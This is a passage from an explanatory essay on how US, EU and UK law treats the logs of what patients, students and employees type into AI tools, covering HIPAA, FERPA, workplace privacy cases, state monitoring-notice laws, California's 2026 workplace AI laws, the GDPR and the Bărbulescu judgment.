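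Patient information copied into a prompt log is harder to guard than the original record. Medical record software can check whether a nurse is on a patient's care team, but a prompt log may hold details of hundreds of patients under one nurse's name. An investigator who reads that nurse's chats will learn about patients who have nothing to do with the investigation. If a thief copied the log, the hospital would have to search through free text to work out which patients to notify.

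The Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard limits this exposure. According to the eCFR, a hospital must identify which staff need patients' information for their work and which categories they need. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* says the standard aims to prevent uses and disclosures that aren't needed for a particular purpose. The rule exempts disclosures to clinicians for treatment, but that exemption doesn't cover checking prompts for misuse.

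A security analyst investigating sign-ins at 3 a.m. needs to see times and devices but doesn't need to see diagnoses. A privacy officer who suspects that a doctor looked up a neighbour may need to read that conversation, but not the doctor's other chats. Letting the whole IT department search and read every prompt would be very hard to justify.

Because the log contains patients' information, the duty to record activity applies to the log as well. Reviewers who browse their colleagues' chats should therefore leave a record, which gives clinicians some indirect protection. But the law requires that record to protect patients. If a reviewer reads a colleague's chat about a divorce and it mentions no patient, HIPAA gives the colleague no grounds for complaint.

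### A revision that has stalled

The Security Rule, most of which dates from 2003, labels many of its detailed measures either "required", such as activity review, or "addressable", such as encryption. A hospital can skip an addressable measure if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable and adopts a reasonable equivalent where one exists.

In January 2025 HHS proposed to end this distinction and require a comprehensive technology inventory, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The inventory would presumably have to include AI tools. Organizations would also find it much harder to leave prompt logs unencrypted, although the EHR Association complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal refers to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

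HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other groups asked it to withdraw the proposal because of the cost and the deadlines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. HHS has since moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The proposal was still pending in November 2026, so the existing rule still applies.

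HHS did finish a separate revision of the Privacy Rule, published on 19 November 2026 and effective from 19 January 2027. Its main aims are to help organisations coordinate care and to improve patients' access to their information, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. From 19 July 2027, hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*.

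Patients are entitled to see the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. These probably include an AI summary that a doctor relied on, wherever the hospital stores it, but probably not a security copy that no clinician consults.

### Patients who use the hospital's own chatbot

HIPAA protects what a patient types into a hospital's chatbot. A patient who signs in and describes chest pain, for example, has given the hospital identifiable health information. A company that runs the chatbot for the hospital is a business associate under HIPAA. If the patient described the same pain to ChatGPT on a personal account, HIPAA wouldn't apply to OpenAI's copy of the chat.

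An anonymous visitor who asks the hospital's chatbot about parking reveals nothing about anyone's health. A visitor who describes symptoms without signing in, while the website records their IP address, is harder to classify. In 2024 a federal court in Texas rejected HHS's view that an IP address combined with a visit to a public page about a medical condition could count as protected information. The visitor might be a student or a worried relative. Someone who types "I am 12 weeks pregnant and bleeding" leaves much less doubt about whose health is at issue, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on that decision for its chatbot.

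The hospital may have a nurse read a protected chat and phone the patient, because this counts as treatment. It may also check chats for bad advice as part of its operations. If a chat reveals a serious and imminent threat, the Privacy Rule allows but doesn't require the hospital to tell somebody who can help prevent it, including the police. The hospital generally can't sell the chats or use them to market another company's products without the patient's written authorisation.

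Patients who think a hospital has broken these rules can complain to HHS, which can impose fines. They can't sue under HIPAA itself, although state law may give them a claim.

### People who thought HIPAA covered ChatGPT

Some people mistakenly believe that HIPAA protects what they tell a general-purpose chatbot. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar health rules protected these conversations. One reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have access to laws like HIPAA. Another had signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar.

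These seven may have spoken freely because they thought they had a protection that they didn't have. But thirteen of the 21 worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders obtaining their chats, and ten withheld or disguised details or took other precautions. One woman asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old character in a book, then discussed her own troubles through the character.

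The ten people said that their precautions made them far more comfortable about sharing their feelings. Disguise is a downside of feeling watched, but it also helped these people keep talking. A hospital that read only their prompts might think a real cry for help was fiction.

Kwesi and colleagues left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it. Even so, 21 volunteers from a paid research website can't show how common the mistake is, and the researchers had no chat logs to check against people's accounts. They also didn't study clinicians, who know HIPAA better but might wrongly assume that a "HIPAA-compliant" label on their hospital's AI tool means their own privacy is protected too.

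### A doctor asks about their own drinking

Suppose a doctor types into the hospital's staff tool that they have been drinking most nights and asks whether they need help. The hospital has received a message about an identifiable person's health, but HIPAA may not protect it. NIST, quoting the regulations, lists an exclusion for employment records that a health care organisation holds "in its role as employer".

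The regulations don't define employment records. But the hospital gave the doctor the tool for work and keeps the log partly to monitor staff, so it probably holds the message in its role as employer. If so, HIPAA doesn't stop a manager from reading it. Stricter federal rules on addiction records don't prevent this either, because they mainly cover records created by specialised treatment programmes, as The National Law Review explains.

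If the doctor were also a patient at the hospital and typed the same words into the patients' chatbot, HIPAA would protect those words, and a manager who read them out of curiosity would be snooping. The doctor might not realise that this protection depends on which of the hospital's two chat windows they used.

The hospital also has a duty to its patients. If the doctor wrote that they had operated that morning after drinking, the hospital would need to act at once. A message about drinking at home is a reason to offer confidential help. If it led to a disciplinary meeting instead, other doctors would probably hear about it and ask the same question elsewhere or not at all. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to distinguish between the two messages.

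### A student at the campus clinic

When a student tells a campus clinic's chatbot about her panic attacks before an appointment, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, even though the clinic employs doctors and nurses. The law's definition of protected health information excludes student health records that fall under FERPA. According to The HIPAA Journal, HIPAA would protect the records of a non-student who used the same clinic, provided the university was otherwise subject to it.

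Many universities with clinics don't have to follow HIPAA's rules, because their only health records are students' records. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore quotes this point from joint guidance that HHS and the Department of Education issued in 2019. A student at one of these universities therefore can't count on the Security Rule to make the university record and review who opened her AI chat.

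FERPA has a category for "treatment records", which clinicians make or use only to treat a student who is an adult or in college. These records must be available only to the people providing the treatment, although the student can have a doctor of her choice review them. A chat that only the clinic's staff could open might qualify. If the university's security team could search it for misuse, it would probably become an ordinary education record, even if the team had never opened it. The student could then demand to inspect it herself, but the university could also share it with any official who had a legitimate educational interest.

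If a student typed a message to a chatbot at the university's hospital, HIPAA would generally apply, because the hospital treats people whether or not they are students. JD Supra's *HIPAA versus FERPA* contrasts this with a separate student clinic that a hospital runs on the university's behalf. Students' records at such a clinic fall under FERPA, even if the clinic carries the hospital's name.

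## Employees in the United States: expectations of privacy and notice

If a doctor told the hospital's staff AI tool about their own drinking, HIPAA probably wouldn't stop a manager from reading it. The doctor would have to rely on employment and privacy law, where much depends on what the hospital had told its staff about monitoring. Most American employers can also dismiss people without giving a reason, so an employee may never learn that a prompt counted against them.

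### How a policy removes an expectation of privacy

American courts often ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning that the person actually expected privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. For example, a person can reasonably expect privacy for a letter in a drawer at home, but not for a conversation shouted across an open-plan office. An employer can weaken its employees' expectation of privacy by announcing in advance that it may monitor them.

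For public employees, the test comes from the Fourth Amendment. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a California state hospital suspected a psychiatrist, Magno Ortega, of misconduct, and they searched his office and took personal items while he was on leave. The Supreme Court accepted that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his desk and filing cabinets, and the leading opinion noted that the hospital had no policy against keeping personal things there. But that opinion also concluded that a work-related search by a public employer needs no warrant and only has to be reasonable in its purpose and scope.

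In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department had given officers pagers under a policy that they should expect no privacy. A lieutenant then said he wouldn't read the messages of officers who paid for going over the monthly limit. When Sergeant Jeff Quon kept going over it, the department obtained transcripts of his messages from the pager company to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. Many of the messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit.

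The Court assumed, without deciding, that the lieutenant's assurance had given Quon a reasonable expectation of privacy. It still upheld the search because the department had a work-related reason, read only two months of messages and left out those he had sent off duty. If the payroll officer's university is public, a clear notice that administrators may read her chats would weaken her claim to privacy. She could still object if the university read a year of her chats just to decide how many licences to buy.

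The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private employers. Their staff can sue for "intrusion upon seclusion", but usually have to show that the intrusion would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a company had repeatedly assured staff that it would keep their emails confidential and not use them as grounds for dismissal. It then fired a manager over emails to his supervisor. A federal court in Pennsylvania ruled for the company, finding that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he voluntarily sent over its system. This is an old trial-court decision, and another judge might take the promise more seriously. But if a private university promises not to read AI chats, its staff may not be able to enforce that promise through this kind of lawsuit.

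### Consent and the employer's own system

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 applies to both private and public employers. Its Wiretap Act forbids intercepting messages as people send them, and its Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to stored messages.

The federal Wiretap Act and Stored Communications Act both have exceptions that suit employers. The Wiretap Act allows interception if one party to the communication consents, and an employee who signs a clear monitoring policy has normally consented. The Stored Communications Act exempts access authorised by the provider of the communications service. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this exception to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on its own server. The Wiretap Act's exception for providers is narrower and covers only what is necessary to run the service or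 protect the provider's rights and property. Scanning for leaked customer data is more likely to qualify than searching for gossip about managers.

AI tools make it less clear who the provider is. Copilot prompts are stored in the employer's own email system, while other tools keep chats on the AI company's servers. In an earlier stage of Quon's case, an appeals court held that the pager company had broken the Stored Communications Act by giving the transcripts to the city, which paid for the service but had neither sent nor received the messages. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place. An AI company that handed over chats without the employee's consent might face a similar claim, but it can avoid this by having users agree to administrators' access when they set up their accounts.

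*Who's Got the Power* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, argues that state and federal privacy laws often fail to protect workers. For prompt logs, the main reason is probably the consent exception, because an employee who needs the AI tool for work can hardly refuse the policy that comes with it.

### Telling a lawyer, telling a chatbot

Messages to a lawyer get stronger protection. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), a nursing manager used a company laptop to email her lawyer from a personal, password-protected Yahoo account. After she resigned and sued for discrimination, the company recovered copies from the laptop, and its lawyers read them. New Jersey's highest court held that the messages were still confidential. The company's policy hadn't mentioned personal web accounts or warned that the laptop would save copies. The court added that even a clear policy could not have entitled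 the company to read them.

In 2011 a California appeals court held that attorney-client privilege didn't cover emails a woman had sent her lawyer from her work account after her employer had warned her that it might read them. A managed AI account is more like her work account than like Stengart's personal Yahoo account, and an employee's claim to privacy in it is probably weaker than hers because a chatbot isn't a lawyer.

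In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect documents a defendant had written with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defences, and FBI agents seized about 31 of them from his home. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Claude was not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to others, and that Heppner hadn't gone to Claude for legal advice. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

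Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the reports didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy. He left open whether privilege might apply if a lawyer had told a client to use the tool. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and argues that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide.

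Other courts have been more protective of work product, including in disputes between employees and employers. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself sued her former employer for discrimination and admitted using ChatGPT to help draft her court filings. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?* reports that the company demanded everything about her use of AI for the case, including her prompts. A federal court in Michigan refused the demand in February 2026. It called AI programs "tools, not persons", according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations*. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that she would have lost work-product protection only if she had disclosed the material to the company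 or in a way likely to reach it.

In March a federal court in Colorado took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X*, another discrimination case, but made the employee name the AI tool he had used. Two state courts followed in June, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). The New York court blocked subpoenas to an AI provider for a self-represented defendant's chats. The Texas court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who had lawyers, but ordered his side to disclose which case documents he had shared with the tool. These are all trial-court rulings, so higher courts may disagree.

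Warner's chats kept their protection partly because OpenAI was unlikely to pass them to the company she was suing. An employee who prepared a case against her employer on a managed account would have much less protection, because the employer would already have access to the log. Spencer Fane advises litigants to use business versions of AI tools because the contracts promise confidentiality, but those contracts protect the employer from outsiders and do not stop it from reading an employee's chats.

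Work-product protection also depends on timing, because it covers preparation for a lawsuit, and an employee who uses AI to draft a complaint about a bullying manager may not yet be planning one. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* points out that prompts containing names, dates and statements could later become evidence, especially if her version of events changes. Prompts entered through a personal account could become evidence too.

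### States that require a warning

Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Connecticut's law applies when an employer uses computers or other means to collect information on its premises about employees' activities or communications. The employer must give written notice of the kinds of monitoring it may use. It can skip the notice if it reasonably suspects misconduct and expects the monitoring to produce evidence. Because of the words "on its premises", it is unclear how far the law protects someone typing prompts at home.

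Delaware employers can either notify employees of monitoring on each day they use the company's email or internet, or give a single notice that the employee acknowledges. New York requires private employers to give new staff a written notice, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice in a visible place. Both laws cover internet use, so they probably cover monitoring of prompts typed into a web-based AI tool. Both exempt some system maintenance and protection that doesn't target individuals.

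None of the three laws requires an employer to justify its monitoring, name the AI tool, explain who can read the chats or say when it will delete them. A notice that reads "We may monitor all internet use" would probably be enough. Such a notice gives the employer evidence of consent without answering the questions that make people cautious. The penalties are also small, at $100 per violation in Delaware and $500 to $3,000 in the other two states, where they rise with repeat violations.

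Many employees elsewhere may not receive even that. In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, a survey by the main American federation of trade unions, 7 per cent of working respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored their work, and 70 per cent said it had not. Ninety-four per cent thought workers should know. The survey had 1,588 respondents, according to Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*.

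The 70 per cent must include people whose employers don't monitor them with AI and so have nothing to disclose, which means it doesn't measure secret monitoring. The AFL-CIO also campaigns for disclosure rules. But monitoring in general is common. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which 69 per cent of American workers reported at least one kind of electronic monitoring and 52 per cent reported monitoring of their devices. People can only report monitoring they know about, so the true figures could be higher.

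### Employees who organise

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not punish them for it, spy on their organising or give them the impression that they are being spied on.

If a warehouse worker asks the company's AI tool to turn several colleagues' complaints about the heat into a petition, firing the worker for that would almost certainly be illegal. Setting a classifier to look for the word "union" would probably be illegal too. A manager who mentioned the petition before anyone had sent it could also break the law, because the worker would reasonably conclude that the company had been reading the drafts.

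The protection has large gaps. It excludes supervisors and public employees. If the payroll officer's university is public, she isn't covered, although state law may protect her. A complaint about one person's own treatment usually doesn't count as acting together. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that employers could generally limit their email systems to business use, as long as they didn't single out union messages. The same reasoning could let an employer keep petitions out of its AI tool.

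In 2022 the Board's chief prosecutor proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively illegal if, taken as a whole, it would tend to discourage organising. A successor withdrew the proposal in 2025. Steffens testified to a House of Representatives committee that the penalties for spying on organisers were "laughably slight", giving the example of an order to post a notice admitting the violation. The Board can also order employers to reinstate workers they fired illegally and pay their lost wages.

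### From security data to a layoff list

Employers can collect data for security and later use it to judge performance. A count of each person's AI use helps a security team notice a stolen account that suddenly sends thousands of prompts. The same count can show managers whether staff are using an expensive tool. Once a dashboard shows the count next to people's names, managers can easily rank staff by it, and the company can use that ranking when it has to choose whom to dismiss, without reading any prompts or collecting new data.

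*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that 26 employees sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, in July 2026. Meta had announced 8,000 layoffs in May, about 10 per cent of its workforce. The employees allege that Meta chose whom to lay off partly by using internal AI systems, keystroke and activity data, algorithm-assisted performance rankings, and dashboards of AI token usage. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, so a token count roughly measures how much someone uses AI.

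All 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. About half had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for someone. They argue that people on leave couldn't build up the scores, and that Meta broke laws on disability, pregnancy and family leave by not adjusting for this.

Suppose two engineers each use 100,000 tokens in every week they work. Over 26 weeks, one uses 2.6 million, while the other, who takes 16 weeks of parental leave, uses 1 million. A ranking by total use would put the second engineer far lower, although both work the same way. Dividing by weeks worked would remove this error, but it wouldn't help someone whose disability slows their typing, or someone who uses less AI because they don't need it.

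Meta said that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. When Ortutay and Olson reported the case, no court had ruled on the allegations. All 26 were still employed and were due to start leaving on 22 July. Even if every allegation is true, the case doesn't show that Meta originally collected the data for security. The allegations also concern how much people used AI, not what they typed.

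Monitoring data can also end up outside the company. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* that a workplace monitoring app shared data with Facebook and a Russian search engine.

### What California restricts

California's consumer privacy law is the nearest thing in American employment law to purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. It has fully covered employees' data since 2023. A company must tell staff what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. It may use the data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it disclosed or to a compatible one. Employees can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. These rights should extend to prompts stored under their names.

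An employer can weaken this limit by listing performance management among its purposes from the start. The law also covers only businesses above certain sizes and exempts public bodies and most non-profit organisations. An engineer at a software company would therefore usually have these rights, but staff at Sonoma State University and many hospitals would not. Employees generally can't sue for violations unless there has been a data breach.

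On 30 September 2026 the governor signed four more laws on AI and surveillance at work, but none limits the storage of prompts.

| Law | What it restricts | Reach over prompt logs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based on automated scores | Not the log itself, but probably flags used against an employee |
| AB 1883 | AI that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system | Not the log itself, but possibly classifiers that look for distress |
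| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Almost none |
| SB 951 | Layoff notices when AI replaces jobs | None |

*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, but excludes databases. A classifier that labels an employee's chat "harassment" would therefore probably be covered if the employer used the label to help decide on discipline. A manager who only searched the log and read the chat would not be using such a system.

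From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely because of such an output. An employer that relies mainly on one must have a person corroborate the output and must tell the employee in writing. The reviewer can use the same data as the software, so reading the flagged chat might be enough. That would still catch many false positives if the reviewer read the whole conversation.

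Employees can then ask for a description of the data the software used about them. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of data and a right to sue. In the final version, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The law doesn't define "termination", so employers may dispute whether it covers layoffs like Meta's.

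California's AB 1883 could restrict employers' monitoring for self-harm. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use surveillance tools that apply AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. The definition of a surveillance tool includes software that collects communications. A hospital that uses a classifier to infer despair from a nurse's prompts would therefore arguably violate the law. The law also allows tools that "ensure safety", but it is unclear whether this permits inferring emotions for safety reasons or only safety tools that don't infer them. Californian hospitals should settle the question before the law takes effect, which is expected on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*.

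An earlier draft of AB 1883 would also have stopped employers from using surveillance to infer whether workers were engaging in protected activity, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That provision would have helped the warehouse worker with the petition, but it isn't in the final law. SB 947 does forbid using automated systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them for it.

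The other two laws matter little here. The ban on monitoring in bathrooms in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) doesn't apply if an employee voluntarily brings in a device, as most people who might type a prompt there would. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must list the tasks AI will take over in notices of mass layoffs, but they don't have to disclose whether the AI learned those tasks from employees' own prompts, as the accountant in an earlier example feared.

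Supporters of stricter rules point to *Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report by research and labour organisations. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) says the report draws on interviews with 25 workers in fields such as health care, warehousing and software. The report names dozens of monitoring products, describes workers who lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to appeal to, and calls for rights to know about monitoring, correct the data and appeal decisions. Interviews with 25 people can show that such cases occur but not how common they are, and the evidence Lansing describes is mostly about cameras, trackers and biometric data, not AI prompts.

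### Has anyone lost a job over a prompt?

In September 2026 the academic Sam Illingworth said that no employer had been shown to discipline someone for what they typed into an AI tool the employer provided. No clear American counterexample seems to be public. The Meta lawsuit is about the amount of AI use, and the employer in *Warner* wanted a former employee's prompts from her own ChatGPT account to use in court.

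The closest case comes from Australia. In February 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that the accounting firm KPMG had fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to answer an internal test about AI. KPMG had used its own detection software to catch more than two dozen staff cheating with AI in internal tests. Illingworth's statement is wrong if KPMG provided the tool the partner used and "typed" includes uploading a file.

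The lack of public cases is weak evidence that employers don't discipline employees over their prompts. Employers rarely announce why they dismissed someone, and many disputes end in confidential settlements. A manager could also learn something from a prompt, look for other evidence and cite only that. *Smyth* and *Quon* became known because the employees sued, and each already knew that his employer had read his messages. An employee who wasn't told that a prompt led to their dismissal would have no reason to bring such a case.

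## Necessity and proportionality under European and British law

An American employer can weaken its employees' claim to privacy by warning them that it may read everything they type. In the European Union, a warning is only one of the employer's duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires any institution that stores or searches information about identifiable people to justify doing so, whether or not those people expected privacy. Britain has kept its own version, the UK GDPR, since leaving the EU.

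Whether monitoring is justified depends largely on whether it is necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if the institution couldn't reasonably achieve its aim in a less intrusive way, and proportionate if the intrusion is no greater than the aim justifies. Reading every prompt might be the only way to find out which employee had mocked the chief executive, but it would almost certainly be disproportionate.

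### Who has to justify the log

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. If the payroll officer worked at a university in Dublin, the university would be the controller of the log containing her letter about medical treatment, and Microsoft would mostly be its processor. If she complained, the university couldn't defend itself by blaming Microsoft's default settings.

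A provider that uses chats for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and has to justify it separately. Training a model on customers' prompts is a clear example. Keeping flagged chats for two years to enforce the provider's own usage policy, as Anthropic does, is probably another.

### Finding a lawful basis

The controller needs at least one of six lawful bases for each purpose. Consent is the most obvious basis but usually the weakest, because people must give it freely and can withdraw it at any time. Employees and pupils who need the AI tool are rarely free to refuse. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The families had agreed, but the authority found their consent invalid because the pupils depended on the school.

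Private employers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interests". The employer must have a genuine and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the employee's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The employee's reasonable expectations still matter, but only as part of this balance. A private university in Dublin would have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of payroll data. Checking prompts for bank details might be necessary for that, but storing the officer's letter for a year would be much harder to justify.

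Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing personal data in their official tasks, so a state school usually has to show that monitoring is necessary for a public task the law gives it. Official safeguarding guidance in England expects schools to monitor what pupils do online, which supports looking for signs of danger but not ranking pupils by how often they use a chatbot.

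The officer's diagnosis is subject to a stricter rule. Health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of data, which an institution may process only if it also meets one of a short list of conditions. The list doesn't include legitimate interests, and although it includes explicit consent, that has the same weakness as ordinary consent. Other conditions cover duties under employment law, legal claims and important public interests set out in national law. Britain's conditions include safeguarding children, so a British school has clearer legal grounds for detecting self-harm than an employer has for detecting depression.

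An institution can't easily avoid the stricter rule, even if most chats are harmless. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items, the restriction covers the whole set if it contains even one. A log of several thousand chats almost certainly contains a sensitive item.

### What users can find out

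An institution must tell people why it is collecting their data, on what lawful basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. The notice "We may monitor all internet use" falls far short of these requirements, though it would probably satisfy the notice laws of three American states.

High-risk monitoring also requires a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, describes the assessment as a systematic way to test necessity and proportionality, identify risks and decide how to reduce them. It lists profiling and continuous monitoring as examples of when the law requires one. Scanning every prompt would almost certainly require one too. Replacing names with codes, as Microsoft Purview does, reduces the risk, but the chats remain personal data. If a high risk remains, the institution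 must consult the regulator before monitoring begins.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal. The restriction may apply even if a manager signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's flag might count as a decision if an employer almost always suspended the people it flagged.

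Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. It allows most of them if people can learn about the decision, give their side, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special-category data. The Act also removes the balancing test from legitimate interests for a few purposes, including detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, but the processing must still be necessary.

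Users can request a copy of their own data without giving a reason, and should normally receive it within a month. The copy should include prompts, answers and any flags attached to them, except where disclosure would harm someone else's rights. Users can also ask whether anyone has looked at their data. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, an employee who was also a customer discovered that colleagues had looked at his customer data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but usually not their names. The payroll officer could use the same right to learn whether anyone had opened her letter.

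The European Commission has proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. This could hurt employees who request their logs as evidence in a dispute. But the proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

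### The engineer who wrote to his fiancée

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, protects private life and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on employers who read workers' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment and had told staff that it had dismissed someone for breaking this rule. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, then asked him to explain his internet use. He said he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later the company showed him a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

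The European court ruled in Bărbulescu's favour by eleven votes to six, according to SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017). The case was against Romania rather than the company, and the court found that the Romanian courts had violated his rights by failing to protect his privacy properly. He had known about the ban, but apparently nobody had told him the company might read what he wrote. The judgment lists six factors that national courts should consider.

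Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each type five prompts a day into its AI tool. Software checks all 10,000 prompts for customer records and card numbers. It blocks about 20 a day and shows each sender the reason. Two security analysts can open a blocked prompt, and the software keeps no copy of the others.

Notice is the easiest factor to satisfy. Before the scan starts, the company must explain that software will examine the content of prompts and that an analyst may read the blocked ones. A rule against pasting customer data is not enough, since Bărbulescu had signed a comparable rule.

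The scan's weakest point is the extent of its monitoring. It covers everyone, has no end date and examines content as well as metadata, and the court treats examining content as distinctly more invasive. In the company's favour, people see only about one prompt in 500. The court didn't settle how much less intrusive it is for software to check a message than for a person to read it, because Bărbulescu's employer had printed out his messages.

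The company also needs a legitimate reason, and a general fear of leaks may be too vague. A Romanian court had mentioned damage to computer systems and the loss of trade secrets, but the European Court of Human Rights called these examples "theoretical" because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to such risks. An employer has a much stronger reason if its staff handle customer records every day and have pasted some into chatbots before.

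There must be no less intrusive way to do the same job. A scan that checks prompts for card numbers as users send them and discards everything else is about as unintrusive as a content scan can be. Storing every prompt for a year so an analyst could search for leaks later would be much harder to defend. The company might also have to explain why it scans the prompts of designers who never see customer records.

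The consequences for the employee also matter, and so does whether the company uses the results only for its declared aim. Having a prompt blocked with an explanation is mild compared with losing a job, as Bărbulescu did. If an analyst opened a blocked prompt, found a job application in it and told the employee's manager, the company would be using a security check for a purpose it had not declared.

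The last factor is safeguards, especially a guarantee that the employer can't read content unless it has warned the employee that it might. The company should also record each time an analyst opens a prompt. The court adds that employees need access to a judge who can decide whether the monitoring was lawful.

A scan this narrow would probably be lawful. A court could still object to the number of people it covers, because strengths on other factors don't automatically offset that.

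### The same scan looks for "negative sentiment"

If the company also sets the software to flag prompts with "negative sentiment", and 5 per cent of prompts sound unhappy, the analysts can open another 500 a day.

The company could give employees notice by rewriting its policy, but its reason for looking for unhappy employees would be much weaker than its reason for looking for misuse, because being unhappy breaks no rule. An anonymous survey would be a less intrusive way to learn about morale. If the aim is to find people who might resign or complain, employees have a strong interest in keeping that private.

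The consequences would also fall on the wrong people. A grievance about a bullying manager, drafted with the tool, would probably trigger a flag, and so would the payroll officer's letter about her treatment. An inference that she was depressed could count as health data, and the company would then need to meet one of the special conditions for processing it. Safeguards would also help less, because employees can show that a card number was invented but would find it difficult to prove that they weren't feeling negative.

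The sentiment category would therefore probably be unlawful even though the leak scan was lawful, because the company has to justify each purpose separately. An employer could make a better case for detecting explicit statements about suicide and sending them only to an occupational health nurse. That purpose is more serious and much narrower, though the employer would still need a condition for using health data.

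### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It probably doesn't cover the sentiment scan, although the description seems to fit exactly. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. They exclude the analysis of written words. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the ban more broadly.

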